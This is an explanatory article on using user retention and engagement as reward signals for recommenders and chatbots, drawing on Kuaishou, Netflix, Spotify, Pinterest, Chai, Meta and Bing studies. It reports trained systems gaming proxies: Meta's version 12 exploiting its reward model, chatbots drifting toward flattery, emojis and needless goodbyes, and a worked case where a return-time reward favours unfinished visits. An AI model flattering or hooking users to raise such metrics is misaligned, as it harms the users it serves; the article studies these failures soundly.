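# Using user retention as a reward signal and how it is gamed

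## What retention measures and how it becomes a target

User retention measures whether, or how often, people come back to a product or keep paying for it over a stated period. Companies that run recommender systems (software that chooses which posts or videos each person sees) and AI assistants such as ChatGPT use it to decide which version of a system to release, and some train the system on it directly. A system trained or selected to bring users back may not always serve them. People tend to come back to things that help them, but they also come back out of habit and keep paying for subscriptions they have forgotten about.

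### The common measures

Companies measure retention over different periods. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023), a paper on the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou, defines it as the ratio of users who visit again, usually on the next day. Other companies measure it at seven days, a month or the renewal date.

Suppose five people install an invented app on the first day of a 30-day month, and each starts a monthly subscription that renews automatically.

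| User | When they open the app | Sessions | Average return time | Back on day 2 | Back on day 8 | Renews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruth | Once every day | 30 | 1 day | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lena | Once on days 1, 8, 15, 22 and 29 | 5 | 7 days | No | Yes | Yes |
| Omar | Once on days 1 and 2 | 2 | 1 day | Yes | No | Yes (forgot to cancel) |
| Tom | At 8:00, 12:00 and 16:00 on days 1 and 2 | 6 | 6.4 hours | Yes | No | No |
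| Ines | Once on day 1 | 1 | None | No | No | Yes (forgot to cancel) |
| Whole group | | 44 | 1.5 days | 60% | 40% | 80% |

*Next-day retention* is the share of the group that opens the app on day 2, here three in five. *Seven-day retention* is the share that opens it seven days after the first visit, here two in five. (Some companies count anyone who returns within those seven days, which would make it four in five.) *Daily active users* are the different people who open the app on a given day. There are five on day 1, three on day 2 and one on day 3, and the average over the month is 1.3. *Monthly active users* are those who open it at least once in the month, here all five. A *session* is one visit. *Return time* is the gap between the end of one session and the start of the next. It averages 1.5 days over the group's 39 gaps if we treat each visit as very short. *Subscription renewal*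 is the share of subscribers who keep paying.

Tom has the shortest return time of the five users, but he is the only one who cancels. Ines never comes back, so she has no return time and her departure doesn't lengthen the average. Omar and Ines haven't opened the app for four weeks, but measured by renewal they are as loyal as Ruth. *Churn*, the share of users who leave for good or cancel, is 20% if the company counts cancellations and 60% if it counts people who have stopped opening the app. A team that can choose its own measure will usually find one that makes retention look healthy.

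Retention also drifts when nobody changes the product. *AURO* (2023), a paper on training recommenders to raise retention, reports that the average chance of a user returning to one live app the next day was about 70% in one week and about 81% in another. Cai and colleagues note that weekends and outside events also affect retention. A rise after a redesign is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that the redesign caused it. Companies rely on A/B tests, which give random groups of users different versions over the same days, so that the drift affects both groups alike.

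### Retention and engagement

Engagement is what a user does while using the product, such as clicking, commenting or watching. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a write-up of a workshop of 18 people from large platforms and research institutions, gives the clearest statement of how retention differs. It defines engagement as an action on an item, and retention as a measure of a person's active choice to use the platform. Renewal fits that definition badly, since Omar and Ines renewed by doing nothing, but subscription businesses still count it as retention.

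Engagement and retention usually move together. Cunningham and colleagues report strong evidence that ranking a feed by predicted engagement raises retention. But the two can also move in opposite directions. When YouTube began optimising for watch time as well as clicks in 2012, clicks fell in the short term and retention rose in the long term. Chatbot developers also have to choose between such measures. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024) cautions that retention may not match what a chatbot's developers care about, but then adopts average time spent per visiting user, which has the same problem.

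### From company goal to training reward

"The company maximises retention" can mean several different things, which Cunningham and colleagues sort into four levels. A metric can be a target at one level and absent from the next.

The highest-level target is the company goal. TikTok's "ultimate goal" was to add daily active users, which it pursued through retention and time spent, according to an internal document reported by the New York Times and relayed by Gizmodo. *OpenAI's ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Active Users Seven Months After Target* (Palazzolo and Woo) reports that OpenAI had hoped for a billion weekly active users by the end of 2025 and was still just short seven months later.

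A company can't tell from a company-wide total which team changed it, so it gives each team its own goals, typically over six to twelve months. It judges the team's results against a *holdout*, a random group of users who do not receive the team's new features. If users with the features are active on more days than users in the holdout, the team gets credit for the difference.

The next level down is the *launch gate*, a rule that a new version ships only if chosen metrics hold or improve in an A/B test. These tests typically run for one or two weeks, which is often too short to see people leave. The usual metrics at this level are clicks, impressions (items shown) and quality scores.

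At the bottom is the ranking formula itself, which scores each item for each user. In simplified form:

score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × quality

Here P(click) is a model's estimate of the chance that this user clicks on this item, and the weights w set how much each term counts. The formula need not include retention. Platforms want to know which weights maximise long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues found no consensus on how to estimate them. Testing many settings requires large, long experiments, and inferring the weights from past behaviour mixes up the effect of the feed with differences between users.

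Retention can still shape such a system through the team's decisions about what to change. Engineers propose new weights, some fail the launch gate, and the team uses the yearly comparison with the holdout to decide which kinds of change to try next. After a few hundred rounds, the surviving formula may be very good at bringing people back, even though no model in it learned to predict whether they would return. Chatbots can go through the same selection. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) describes training reward models (models that predict a score, which is then used to steer another model) on events such as whether the conversation continues. A 30-day A/B test then tracked, among other things, how many of the original users were still returning.

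A fifth use goes further and makes retention the training reward. The recommender of Cai and colleagues learns by trial and error to keep return times short. If T₁ is the gap after a user's first session, T₂ the gap after the second and so on, the system tries to minimise

T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

where γ is a number slightly below 1 (0.95 in the live system) that makes distant gaps count a little less. Kuaishou has put this into full use. The pressure on the metric is of another order here. At a launch gate, people choose among the few versions that someone thought to build, while a training reward drives a search through settings that nobody proposed and perhaps nobody will inspect.

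### The assumption underneath

All five uses make sense for users only if people return to what is good for them. The engineering papers tend to state this assumption in passing. Cai and colleagues write that retention reflects user satisfaction. *Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks* (Liu and Xue, 2024) treats it as an overall estimate of how satisfied the user was when the session ended. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) treats users returning daily, weekly or monthly as a sign of usefulness.

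Using retention as a reward signal relies on *revealed preference*, an older idea from economics that people's choices show what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues that platforms rely on this idea too heavily. It gives the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

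Their complaint is mainly about behaviour within a visit, though. In their model, a user's impulsive side can prolong a session, but the forward-looking side decides whether to visit at all. If that is right, a return is better evidence of value than an extra hour of watching. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) builds on this idea with a weaker assumption. It lets impulse bring people back too, but assumes that the pull of impulse fades quickly while the pull of real value lasts. It leaves out long-term addiction, where a person's presence may no longer depend on how good the experience was. This is a large omission, so the assumption is safest for people who decide afresh each time whether to come back.

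### Goodhart's law

Even if the people who return most are also the people who benefit most today, that may change once a company acts on this assumption. Retention is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for something one cares about but cannot measure directly. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to collapse when someone uses it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms by which this happens, and each has an obvious counterpart in retention.

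The mildest problem with targeting retention is noise, which affects any imperfect measure. If a company tests fifty versions of a product and ships the one with the highest retention, that version is probably both good and lucky. Users still benefit, but less than the test suggested.

The link between how often people use a product and how much they benefit from it may also not hold at extreme levels of use. Among ordinary users of a recipe app, those who open it twice a week may well get more from it than those who open it twice a year. We can't infer from this how much someone who opens it forty times a day benefits, because the data included hardly any such people.

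Acting directly on the metric can also make it less informative. In past data, people may have come back because their last visit went well. An alert at nine in the evening brings them back even if it didn't, so returns then carry less information about how visits went. Finally, other people can exploit the metric for their own goals. A video maker who learns that the ranking favours return visits can cut one story into six parts. Manheim and Garrabrant use the (possibly apocryphal) tale of colonial officials in India who paid a bounty for dead cobras, which led people to breed them. *Gaming a metric* means raising it without raising what it stands for. The term doesn't imply bad intent, and a trained system can do it with no notion of what the metric was for.

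How much damage results depends on what else can raise the number. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyzes this mathematically, looking at how well the options with the very highest metric scores serve the goal. The result depends on how the discrepancy between the metric and the goal is distributed. If it follows a bell curve, huge discrepancies are extremely rare and Goodhart's law is very weak. If it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, huge discrepancies are more common than huge benefits, and among the top-scoring options a higher metric score goes with a worse result on the goal. For example, if the best real improvement to a product would raise renewals by one point and confusing cancellation screens would raise them by ten, a search for the largest increase will select the cancellation screens.

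*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) includes cases where the proxy stays informative however hard it is optimised, and the goal rises to its maximum along with it. But it is hard to know which case applies. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found, across a wide range of environments, that optimising a proxy often helps at first and does harm past some threshold. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that there may be no sign of trouble under weak optimisation. A few years of good A/B test results should therefore give only limited reassurance to a company about to train on retention directly.

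A chatbot experiment shows the same pattern with a different proxy. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trained a model towards replies that users were likely to mark with a "Love" reaction. It tested a moderate and an aggressive version against the original, each on at least a million prompts. Giving the reaction more weight brought more reactions, but it also made the model end conversations unnecessarily. The aggressive version received the most reactions and had this problem most, perhaps because users like to react with "Love" to a warm goodbye.

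### Three ways retention can rise

If next-day retention among the five users rises from 60% to 80% because Lena now also opens the app on day 2, at least three different things could have happened.

The product may have got better. Lena found something useful on day 1 and wanted more of it.

Retention can also rise because leaving got harder. Lena would like to move to a rival, but she keeps coming back to this app because her notes are in it. What she would give up by moving is a *switching cost*. Effort that the company adds to the process of leaving is *friction*. If Tom had met five extra screens when he tried to cancel and had given up at the fourth, renewals would have gone from 80% to 100% with the app no better for anyone. Switching costs and friction together make up the *cost of leaving*.

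The remaining possibility is that Lena herself has changed. She may have picked up a habit of checking that she would rather not have, or an assistant may have flattered her into thinking its advice is better than it is. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in 2025 because it was too agreeable. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its assistant to behave, makes the distinction with the example of a good friend, whom people return to because the friend adds something to their lives and not out of compulsion.

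One feature can work in more than one of these ways. A chatbot that remembers past conversations gives better answers, and its users lose that memory if they switch. An A/B test could measure how much the memory feature raised retention, but it would not separate users who stayed for the better answers from those who stayed because starting again elsewhere was too much trouble.

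## How recommenders and chatbots are trained to bring users back

Cai and colleagues present their Kuaishou recommender, RLUR (Reinforcement Learning for User Retention), as one of the first in short video to optimise retention directly. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a score and adjusts so that its later actions score better. Most companies train on something that happens sooner than a user's return, and use retention only to judge the result.

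### Kuaishou's return-time reward

Each time a user's app asks for more videos, RLUR receives a *state*, which describes the user's age, gender and location, their past feedback, the videos from their last three requests and the videos the app could show next. Eight other models have already predicted how long the user would watch each candidate video, whether the view would be short or long, and whether the user would like the video, follow its maker, forward it, comment on it or open the maker's page.

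RLUR doesn't choose videos itself. Its *action* is a set of eight weights between 0 and 4, one for each prediction. The app shows the six videos with the highest

score = a₁ × predicted watch time + a₂ × predicted short view + … + a₈ × predicted page visit

Engineers elsewhere tune formulas like this by hand. Here a neural network sets the weights afresh for every request.

The return-time score is zero during a session. When the user next opens the app, the system assigns the time since the previous session to that session's last request. A *critic* network learns to estimate the discounted sum of future gaps between sessions from a state and a set of weights. An *actor* network learns to pick weights that make this estimate low. The discount of 0.95 applies only between sessions, so the gap after a session counts in full for every request in it.

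RLUR divides each gap between visits by an expected gap to reduce the noise from outside events. A separate classifier estimates the probability that the user will stay away longer than a threshold, which is set so that 60% of gaps are shorter. RLUR multiplies this probability by the threshold to get the expected gap. With a threshold of 20 hours and a probability of 50%, the expected gap is 10 hours, so an actual gap of 12 hours scores 1.2. RLUR caps the score at 3.

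Return times are also biased because heavy users come back quickly whatever they saw. A single policy would learn mostly from them, so Cai and colleagues train one policy for heavy users and another for light users.

Since a return may be days away, RLUR also uses an immediate reward for each request, equal to the seconds that the user watched plus the number of likes, follows, comments and shares. A bonus for unfamiliar situations encourages exploration. A second critic estimates these rewards, and the actor's training gives both critics a weight of 1, so even this system trains on engagement as well as retention. The long delay also makes training unstable, so a further term aims to reduce the influence of data from times when the system behaved very differently.

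In the live test, Cai and colleagues split users at random between RLUR and the cross-entropy method, a standard search that tries many sets of weights and samples new ones near the best. RLUR's lead grew slowly for 80 days, jumped between days 80 and 100, and then settled:

| Measure | RLUR compared with the baseline |
| --- | --- |
| App opens | +0.450% |
| Daily active users | +0.2% |
| Next-day retention | +0.053% |
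| Seven-day retention | +0.063% |

These gains are small. If 800,000 of a million visitors normally come back the next day, a relative gain of 0.053% adds about 424 people. But Cai and colleagues say that 0.01% is statistically significant on platforms of this size. A later Kuaishou paper, *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025), calls a 0.02% gain highly significant. The baseline was already tuned, so the test measures what RLUR adds to existing optimisation.

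App opens rose more than twice as much as daily active users, so at least part of the rise in opens must come from people opening the app more times in a day, which next-day retention does not measure.

### Splitting one visit into three

A return-time reward can improve without anyone being better served. The following example is reasoning about the formula, and not a finding about Kuaishou.

Suppose Ruth opens the app once every 24 hours, finds what she wanted and leaves satisfied. Now suppose a different ranking leaves each visit unfinished, so that she comes back every eight hours for the rest. If every gap has the same length T, and we ignore the length of the visits themselves, the discounted sum is

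T + 0.95T + 0.95²T + … = T / (1 − 0.95) = 20T

One satisfying visit a day scores 20 × 24 = 480 hours, while three unfinished visits a day score 20 × 8 = 160 hours. The system minimises this sum, so it would favour the unfinished visits. Ruth comes back every day in both cases, so next-day retention is the same.

The choice stays the same even if she eventually gets fed up. If she tolerates the unfinished visits for 20 days, stays away for a month and then resumes, the total is about 193 hours, still far below 480. The discount applies per visit, not per calendar day, so after 60 visits her month-long absence counts at less than 5% of its length. The deployed system limits its weight further by capping every absence at three times the expected gap.

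Other parts of RLUR might work against the trick. If the classifier learns to predict that Ruth will return in eight hours, an eight-hour gap earns no special credit. The immediate reward favours long watching, which may well be part of a satisfying visit. The system can only reweight eight predictions, so it can't cut a story into three parts itself. But video makers can, and a ranking that favours quick returns would reward them for it. The extra app opens in the live test could be a result of this trick, but they could equally well be a result of people liking the app more.

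### Why most companies train on something else

Netflix has long used retention to choose between algorithms. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015), in *The Netflix Recommender System*, describe improving them through A/B tests focused on member retention and medium-term engagement. Pan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix*, still call retention the company's "north star", but judge it impractical as the sole training objective. They want a reward that responds to individual recommendations and arrives soon after them. A member may take weeks to finish a series, and a recommender that waits for such feedback becomes outdated and does particularly badly with new titles.

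Figures from Google show how sparse a retention signal can be. Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, followed 2 million infrequent users of a large recommendation platform for five months. Only about 2.3% became frequent users. Over a longer period, the median time to become one was 14 weeks among those who did. A system trained on that event would have very few successes to learn from, and each would typically take months to arrive.

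Spotify's engineers add that even a clear success is hard to trace to a particular cause. If a listener is still a subscriber after 60 days, the reason might be the recommendation that introduced a podcast, later ones that suggested it again, or a playlist from another team. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2024), in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, compare measuring the effect of one recommendation to measuring the effect of one unhealthy meal on a person's lifetime health.

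Companies train on *surrogates*, earlier events that predict the outcome they want. The idea comes from medicine, where a trial may measure blood pressure because waiting for heart attacks takes too long.

Netflix's surrogate reward is a formula based on what a member does with a recommended title. It might combine whether the member played a show, finished it and gave it a thumbs-up. When some of that feedback is still missing, another model predicts it from what has happened so far. Engineers revise the formula repeatedly. Each time, they form a hypothesis about what reflects satisfaction, define a new reward, train a recommender on it and run an A/B test.

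Pan and colleagues report that this loop often runs into a Goodhart problem. A better model earns more of the proxy reward, but online measures of long-term satisfaction stay flat or fall. The company treats the model's improvement as real, and its engineers keep adjusting the reward until the A/B test results turn positive, so retention influences training indirectly.

Spotify chose a surrogate closer to returning. Its "stickiness" models predict how strong a listening habit a particular user will form with a particular podcast. In simplified form:

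long-term value = chance of trying the show × extra future listening if they try it

Suppose a listener has a 20% chance of trying show A, which would lead to one more hour of listening, and an 8% chance of trying show B, which would lead to ten. A recommender trained on first plays picks A. This formula multiplies the chance by the hours, so it values A at 0.2 hours and B at 0.8. Maystre and colleagues found that the shows people are most likely to try are often not the ones they stick with. In one 60-day A/B test, their method raised the listening time attributable to recommendations by 81% for affected users. That figure leaves out listening that starts elsewhere in the app, which may be most of it. A larger experiment found significant gains across the whole app.

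Pinterest searched for surrogates more systematically. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) studied users who had been active on at most one day in each of two weeks, and looked for behaviour on a given day that preceded a rise to at least three active days in each of the next two weeks. About 4% of these users made that change. Given one user who would make the change and one who would not, a model trained on hundreds of thousands of such days could rank the first higher about 65% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

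Clicking on many Pins, or exploring many topics superficially, seemed to predict more future activity, but predicted less once the team adjusted for how many Pins a person had seen. Saving Pins, following chains of related Pins and exploring several topics in depth still predicted more. A surrogate based on raw clicks would therefore have rewarded the wrong behaviour.

Pinterest turned these results into three kinds of reward. The first credits a recommendation for saves, downloads and screenshots later in the session. The second subtracts credit when someone enlarges a Pin and quickly leaves it. The third rewards engagement with a Pin outside the user's established interests. In tests of three to four weeks on the home feed, rewarding downloads and screenshots increased sessions with at least one meaningful action by 0.36%, and the deeper-session rewards increased weekly active users by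 about 0.1%.

At first, the penalty for abandoned Pins used a one-second threshold for everybody. The home feed's overall numbers improved, but longer measurement showed that retention fell among less active users and that the change had drawn activity away from other parts of the app. A month-long test with a half-second threshold for less active users showed positive trends for both them and more active users.

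These surrogates for retention are based partly on correlation. Pinterest found that people whose sessions lasted more than five minutes came back a median of about 2.2 hours sooner than people with shorter sessions, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't establish cause. For example, someone planning a wedding may save more Pins and return sooner because of the wedding, so getting other people to save more Pins might not bring them back.

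Another Pinterest project, *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), trained on whether people returned to the Pins they had saved. In a two-month test with about 12 million users per group, clicks on revisited Pins rose by 0.95% to 1.42%. Total time spent rose by 0.39%, but the number of people spending time on the site rose by only 0.01%. Training on a surrogate for retention can apparently raise engagement without bringing in noticeably more people.

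### When an A/B test points the wrong way

All these companies rely on A/B tests to check that a surrogate still tracks what they want. Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, argues that such tests can mislead even about retention. Users constantly join and leave, and under a stable algorithm, arrivals and departures eventually balance for each type of user. A new algorithm upsets this balance, and the mix of users may take years to settle again. An A/B test measures the new algorithm on the mix of users left by the old one.

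In Ma's example, a recommender serves some users well and others badly. Within each group, some users leave more easily than others. An engineer finds a change that raises recommendation quality by 75% for the badly served users and lowers it by 6.25% for the well served. The figures below come from the model's formulas, with populations in units of one month's new arrivals.

| | Well served | Badly served | All users |
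| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendation quality | 0.75 → 0.70 | 0.25 → 0.44 | |
| Users lost in the first month | 0.50 → 0.59 | 0.50 → 0.38 | 1.00 → 0.97 |
| Users in the long run | 5.33 → 4.49 | 1.78 → 2.37 | 7.11 → 6.86 |

A one-month test shows that a change reduces churn by 3%, so the service approves it, but in the long run the service ends up with 3.5% fewer users. Badly served users leave and are replaced quickly, so the improvement in their retention shows up within a few months. The most loyal of the well-served users stay for 16 months on average under the old algorithm and about 13.5 under the new one, and this loss takes much longer to appear. The total number of users stays above its old level until the seventh month, so a six-month test would also favor the change.

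Ma applies the point to RLUR, whose published comparison ran for 150 days, and is not sure that was long enough. The concern may be weaker for an app that people judge every day than for a service that bills monthly, but loyal users leave both slowly.

The argument is theoretical, with no data behind it. It assumes that users who leave never return, and that the recommender affects whether they leave only through the quality of its recommendations. The bias also arises only when the proportional gain for badly served users is more than nine times the loss for well-served ones. Still, engineers often try to help a neglected group even if the service gets slightly worse for everyone else. Ma also shows that whenever the two groups receive different quality, some change exists that passes a short test but reduces the number of users. A team could therefore ship a series of apparent improvements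 and lose users with each one. A year-long holdout would catch the problem in the table's example, but a two-week test before launch would miss it.

### Chai's filtered replies

Chatbot developers face the same delay. Measuring retention on day 30 takes 30 days, and the users in each group must keep talking to the same model throughout. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* describes how Chai Research got around this on its app, where chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters.

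Chai labeled replies by what users did next, and called these labels *pseudo-labels* because no person had judged the replies. One label marked a reply as good if the user kept talking, and another if the user didn't press the button for an alternative reply. Chai trained a small language model on millions of partial conversations to predict such labels, and used it as the reward model.

The app used *best-of-N* filtering, which left the chatbot itself unchanged. At each turn, the chatbot generated several candidate replies, normally four, and the app sent the one that the reward model scored highest. Generating sixteen candidates lengthened conversations more than generating four, but used more computing power. One extra second of waiting shortened conversations by about 3%, so a metric can change for reasons unrelated to what the chatbot wrote.

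For the retention test, Chai assigned new users to groups of at least 10,000 and followed them for 30 days. Compared with the same chatbot without a reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Day-30 retention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These gains are relative, so if 10 in every 100 new users would normally still be active on day 30, a 30.3% gain raises that to about 13. The margins of error are about 4.5 points, so the combined label's lead over the "no other reply" label is uncertain. The gap between that label and "the conversation continues" is clearer.

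The label that lengthened conversations most did least for retention. A plausible reason is that the simplest version of "the conversation continues" marks the last reply of every conversation as bad, even if it gave the user exactly what they came for. A reward model trained on this label learns to penalize replies that end a conversation well. A request for another reply is a more specific complaint, because the user wanted an answer and disliked the one they got.

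This is good evidence that filtering on user behaviour can greatly increase retention, but weak evidence about whether users benefit. People may have stayed because the replies were less annoying, which would be an improvement, or because the characters had become harder to stop talking to. Chai measured conversation length, retries, star ratings and retention, but none of these is enough to distinguish the two explanations. The retention advantage kept growing over the month, roughly with the logarithm of the number of days, so a one-week test would have understated it.

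### Meta's CharacterFlywheel

Meta has published the most detailed account of training a social chatbot on user behaviour. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta built the model on its own Llama 3.1, tested the first seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and released eight more by April 2025.

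The stated goal is engagement. Training can't follow an engagement metric directly, because the metric exists only for thousands of users over a week and not for a single reply. Meta therefore trains reward models that score single replies. The main one learns from annotators who compare two replies and say which is more engaging. It gives each reply a score r so that

P(annotators choose reply A over reply B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

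Other reward models learn from users. Meta's p(continue) signal is the estimated chance that the user writes back within ten minutes, which closely resembles Chai's first label. Meta also tried models that predict "love", thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, as well as written feedback.

Each round begins with recent conversations. Several models write candidate replies, and the reward models score them. Meta trains the next version to imitate the best replies, then uses reinforcement learning to increase its reward. Finally, Meta runs a seven-day A/B test, typically with 10% of traffic in each group.

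The tests report *engagement breadth* and *engagement depth*. Neither is retention in the usual sense, though breadth is closer. Breadth is the share of days in the test week on which a user was active, averaged over all users. Someone active on three of seven days scores 3/7. Breadth rises when people come back more often within the week, but it doesn't reflect later departures, such as a user leaving in week three. Depth is total activity, such as messages sent, averaged over the users who were active. It can rise because people leave. If one user sends 10 messages and another sends 100, depth is 55, but it rises to 100 if the first user quits.

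The results after launch are below. The win rate is how often a reward model scored the new version's reply above the old version's, on conversations from the public and from Meta's internal testers.

| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, public | Win rate, internal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | −0.38% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.73% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.09% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
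| 11 | +4.47% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.12% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.41% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues say that seven of the eight versions improved engagement. That holds for each metric separately, but only six versions improved both. On each metric, five of the seven gains are clear after allowing for chance.

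Version 12 is a clear example of over-optimizing a proxy. It had the highest public win rate of any version, yet depth fell and breadth did not change. The new version had learned to score well in places where the reward model was unreliable. Meta concluded that win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%. Its own figures only partly support that rule, since versions 11 and 14 also exceeded 65% on public conversations and were the two best by breadth. The 27-point gap between version 12's two win rates, which Meta also treats as a warning, is a better sign of the problem.

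The user signals also caused problems. People often skip the thumbs-up after a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so a model trained on thumbs-up favours long answers over useful questions. People also tend to give it at the end of a conversation, among thanks and goodbyes, which rewards the same kind of flattery that OpenAI found in its withdrawn ChatGPT update. The share of positive reactions differs between types of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image requests, so a reward model can score well by recognising the type and ignoring the quality of the reply. Nie and colleagues judged the user signals too easy to exploit for reinforcement learning, so they used p(continue) and thumbs-up only to choose examples to imitate.

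Removing a bias from the reward model did not always remove it from the chatbot. When Meta stripped emojis from all the text given to the reward model, the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The chatbot was copying and amplifying the style of earlier messages in the conversations it trained on.

Some of the gains came from new features. Letting users ask for images raised breadth by 1.7%. Version 10, which could also send images without a request, added 2.1%, though other changes contributed. Meta also cut the rate at which characters broke their instructions from 26.6% to 5.8% between versions 2 and 8, which users presumably welcomed. The published measures cover engagement, instruction-following, refusals, style and general ability, but not users' own reports of whether the conversations did them any good.

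### How hard a launch gate pushes

A launch gate can select for retention in a chatbot, as in a ranking formula, even if the developer trains only on answer quality. A small edit to a language model can change its behaviour in many unrelated conversations. Some edits will make it slightly more flattering, more likely to end every answer with a question, or less likely to express uncertainty. Edits pass the gate if these side effects bring users back, and fail if they make users less likely to return. Real improvements also pass, but they are harder to produce.

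This argument is based on how gates work, not on a measured effect. The main reply is that the selection is weak. A gate has only two outcomes, pass or fail, so each release provides at most one *bit* of information, the amount in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If nine in ten updates pass, the result carries only about half a bit. RLUR, by contrast, can learn from every return of every user.

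Even weak selection for retention can add up over many updates. Suppose the effects of proposed updates on retention follow a bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1%. If a perfect test ships only the positive ones, the average gain is about 0.04% per proposal, or roughly 4% after a hundred. Real tests have measurement error, and if it is as large as the typical effect, the gain falls by about 30%. The gain falls further if developers block only the updates that clearly reduce retention, or if retention is one of many metrics they consider.

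Testing more candidates would make the gate much stronger. If the company tests 16 versions and ships the one with the highest retention, the choice carries four bits, and the expected gain in the same example rises to about 0.18% per release. Larger and longer tests would help separate real effects from luck, and faster experiments would allow more rounds. At Pinterest, Wang and colleagues rebuilt the system that computes rewards and cut the time between an idea and an experiment from about three weeks to two days.

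Pinterest already uses a search program to adjust how much each predicted reward counts in its ranking, with the aim of improving retention-related metrics while keeping immediate engagement level. A chatbot developer could search over instructions or model variants in the same way, using past A/B test results to generate the next candidates. The developer would then be using A/B tests as a training signal as well as to accept or reject each candidate.

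## Whether returning shows what users want

Choosing the chatbot variant with the highest retention helps users only if they return more often to variants that serve them better. OpenAI argued in August 2025 that regular returns show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". The company also said that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for.

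There are good reasons to think that returning shows what users want. Time spent can go up because a task got harder, but users decide whether to return after they know how the last visit went and have had a chance to try something else. If Tom gets bad advice about his taxes, he may spend twenty minutes arguing with the chatbot, but he'll probably take his next question elsewhere. Returns also reflect things the company never thought to measure. A survey about accuracy won't cover slow answers or an irritating tone, but either could stop people coming back. Returning also takes more of the user's time than giving a thumbs-up, which takes almost none.

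### Making a search engine worse

A bug in an experiment on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, gave users very poor results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng et al., 2012) reports that distinct queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked on more ads because the ads were now better by comparison. The bug therefore looked like a success by the measures Bing's executives were tracking, which were its share of all searches and its revenue per search.

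To find a better measure, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

A session ends after 30 minutes without activity. In an A/B test, the experimenters set the number of users in each group, so that number can't be used to compare versions. Queries per session should usually go down, because a good search engine answers a question in fewer attempts, but they also go down when people give up. The team therefore chose sessions per user as the key metric to increase, assuming that satisfied users come back more.

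Suppose Ruth uses a search engine 20 times a month and needs two queries each time, for a total of 40. If the results get worse, she might use it 18 times and need three queries each time, for a total of 54. Her queries rise by 35% while her sessions fall by 10%. Kohavi and colleagues wanted to increase revenue only if doing so didn't reduce measures like sessions per user.

One way to test their assumption is to make a search engine worse on purpose. Song, Shi and Fu did this in *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance* (2013). For 47 days in early 2011, about half of the 2.2 million users in the experiment, all on a large commercial search engine, got results from an older, weaker ranking algorithm.

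Sessions per user rose for the first three days, perhaps by chance, then eventually fell, though the fall took almost two weeks to become statistically significant. The problem was visible much sooner in queries per session. On the first day, users averaged 3.66 with the worse algorithm and 3.57 with the normal one. Over the whole experiment, people with the worse results used the search engine on an average of 4.500 days, about 0.3% fewer than the 4.515 for everyone else. Song and colleagues found no sign that more of them had abandoned it.

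So retention moved in the right direction, but only slightly. A company that decided what to launch from a one-week test of sessions per user could have approved the worse algorithm. The change was small partly because many popular searches kept the same top results, so many users hardly noticed a difference. A longer test would give slow effects time to appear, but it wouldn't make the measurement much more precise. Kohavi and colleagues found that the margin of error for sessions per user barely shrinks over time, because the differences between users keep growing. To get a more precise measurement, a company needs more users in the test.

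The same researchers also found that people's behaviour can take a long time to recover from bad visits. In a 47-day Bing experiment, possibly the same one, the effect on sessions per user took about three weeks to fade after the experiment ended. A bug gave another group a very bad experience, and that group had not fully recovered after three months. This fits the idea that people decide whether to return partly based on how earlier visits went.

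### Slow tests of feeds

A return to a feed is harder to interpret than a return to a search engine, because people usually open a search engine when they have a question but often open a feed with nothing particular in mind.

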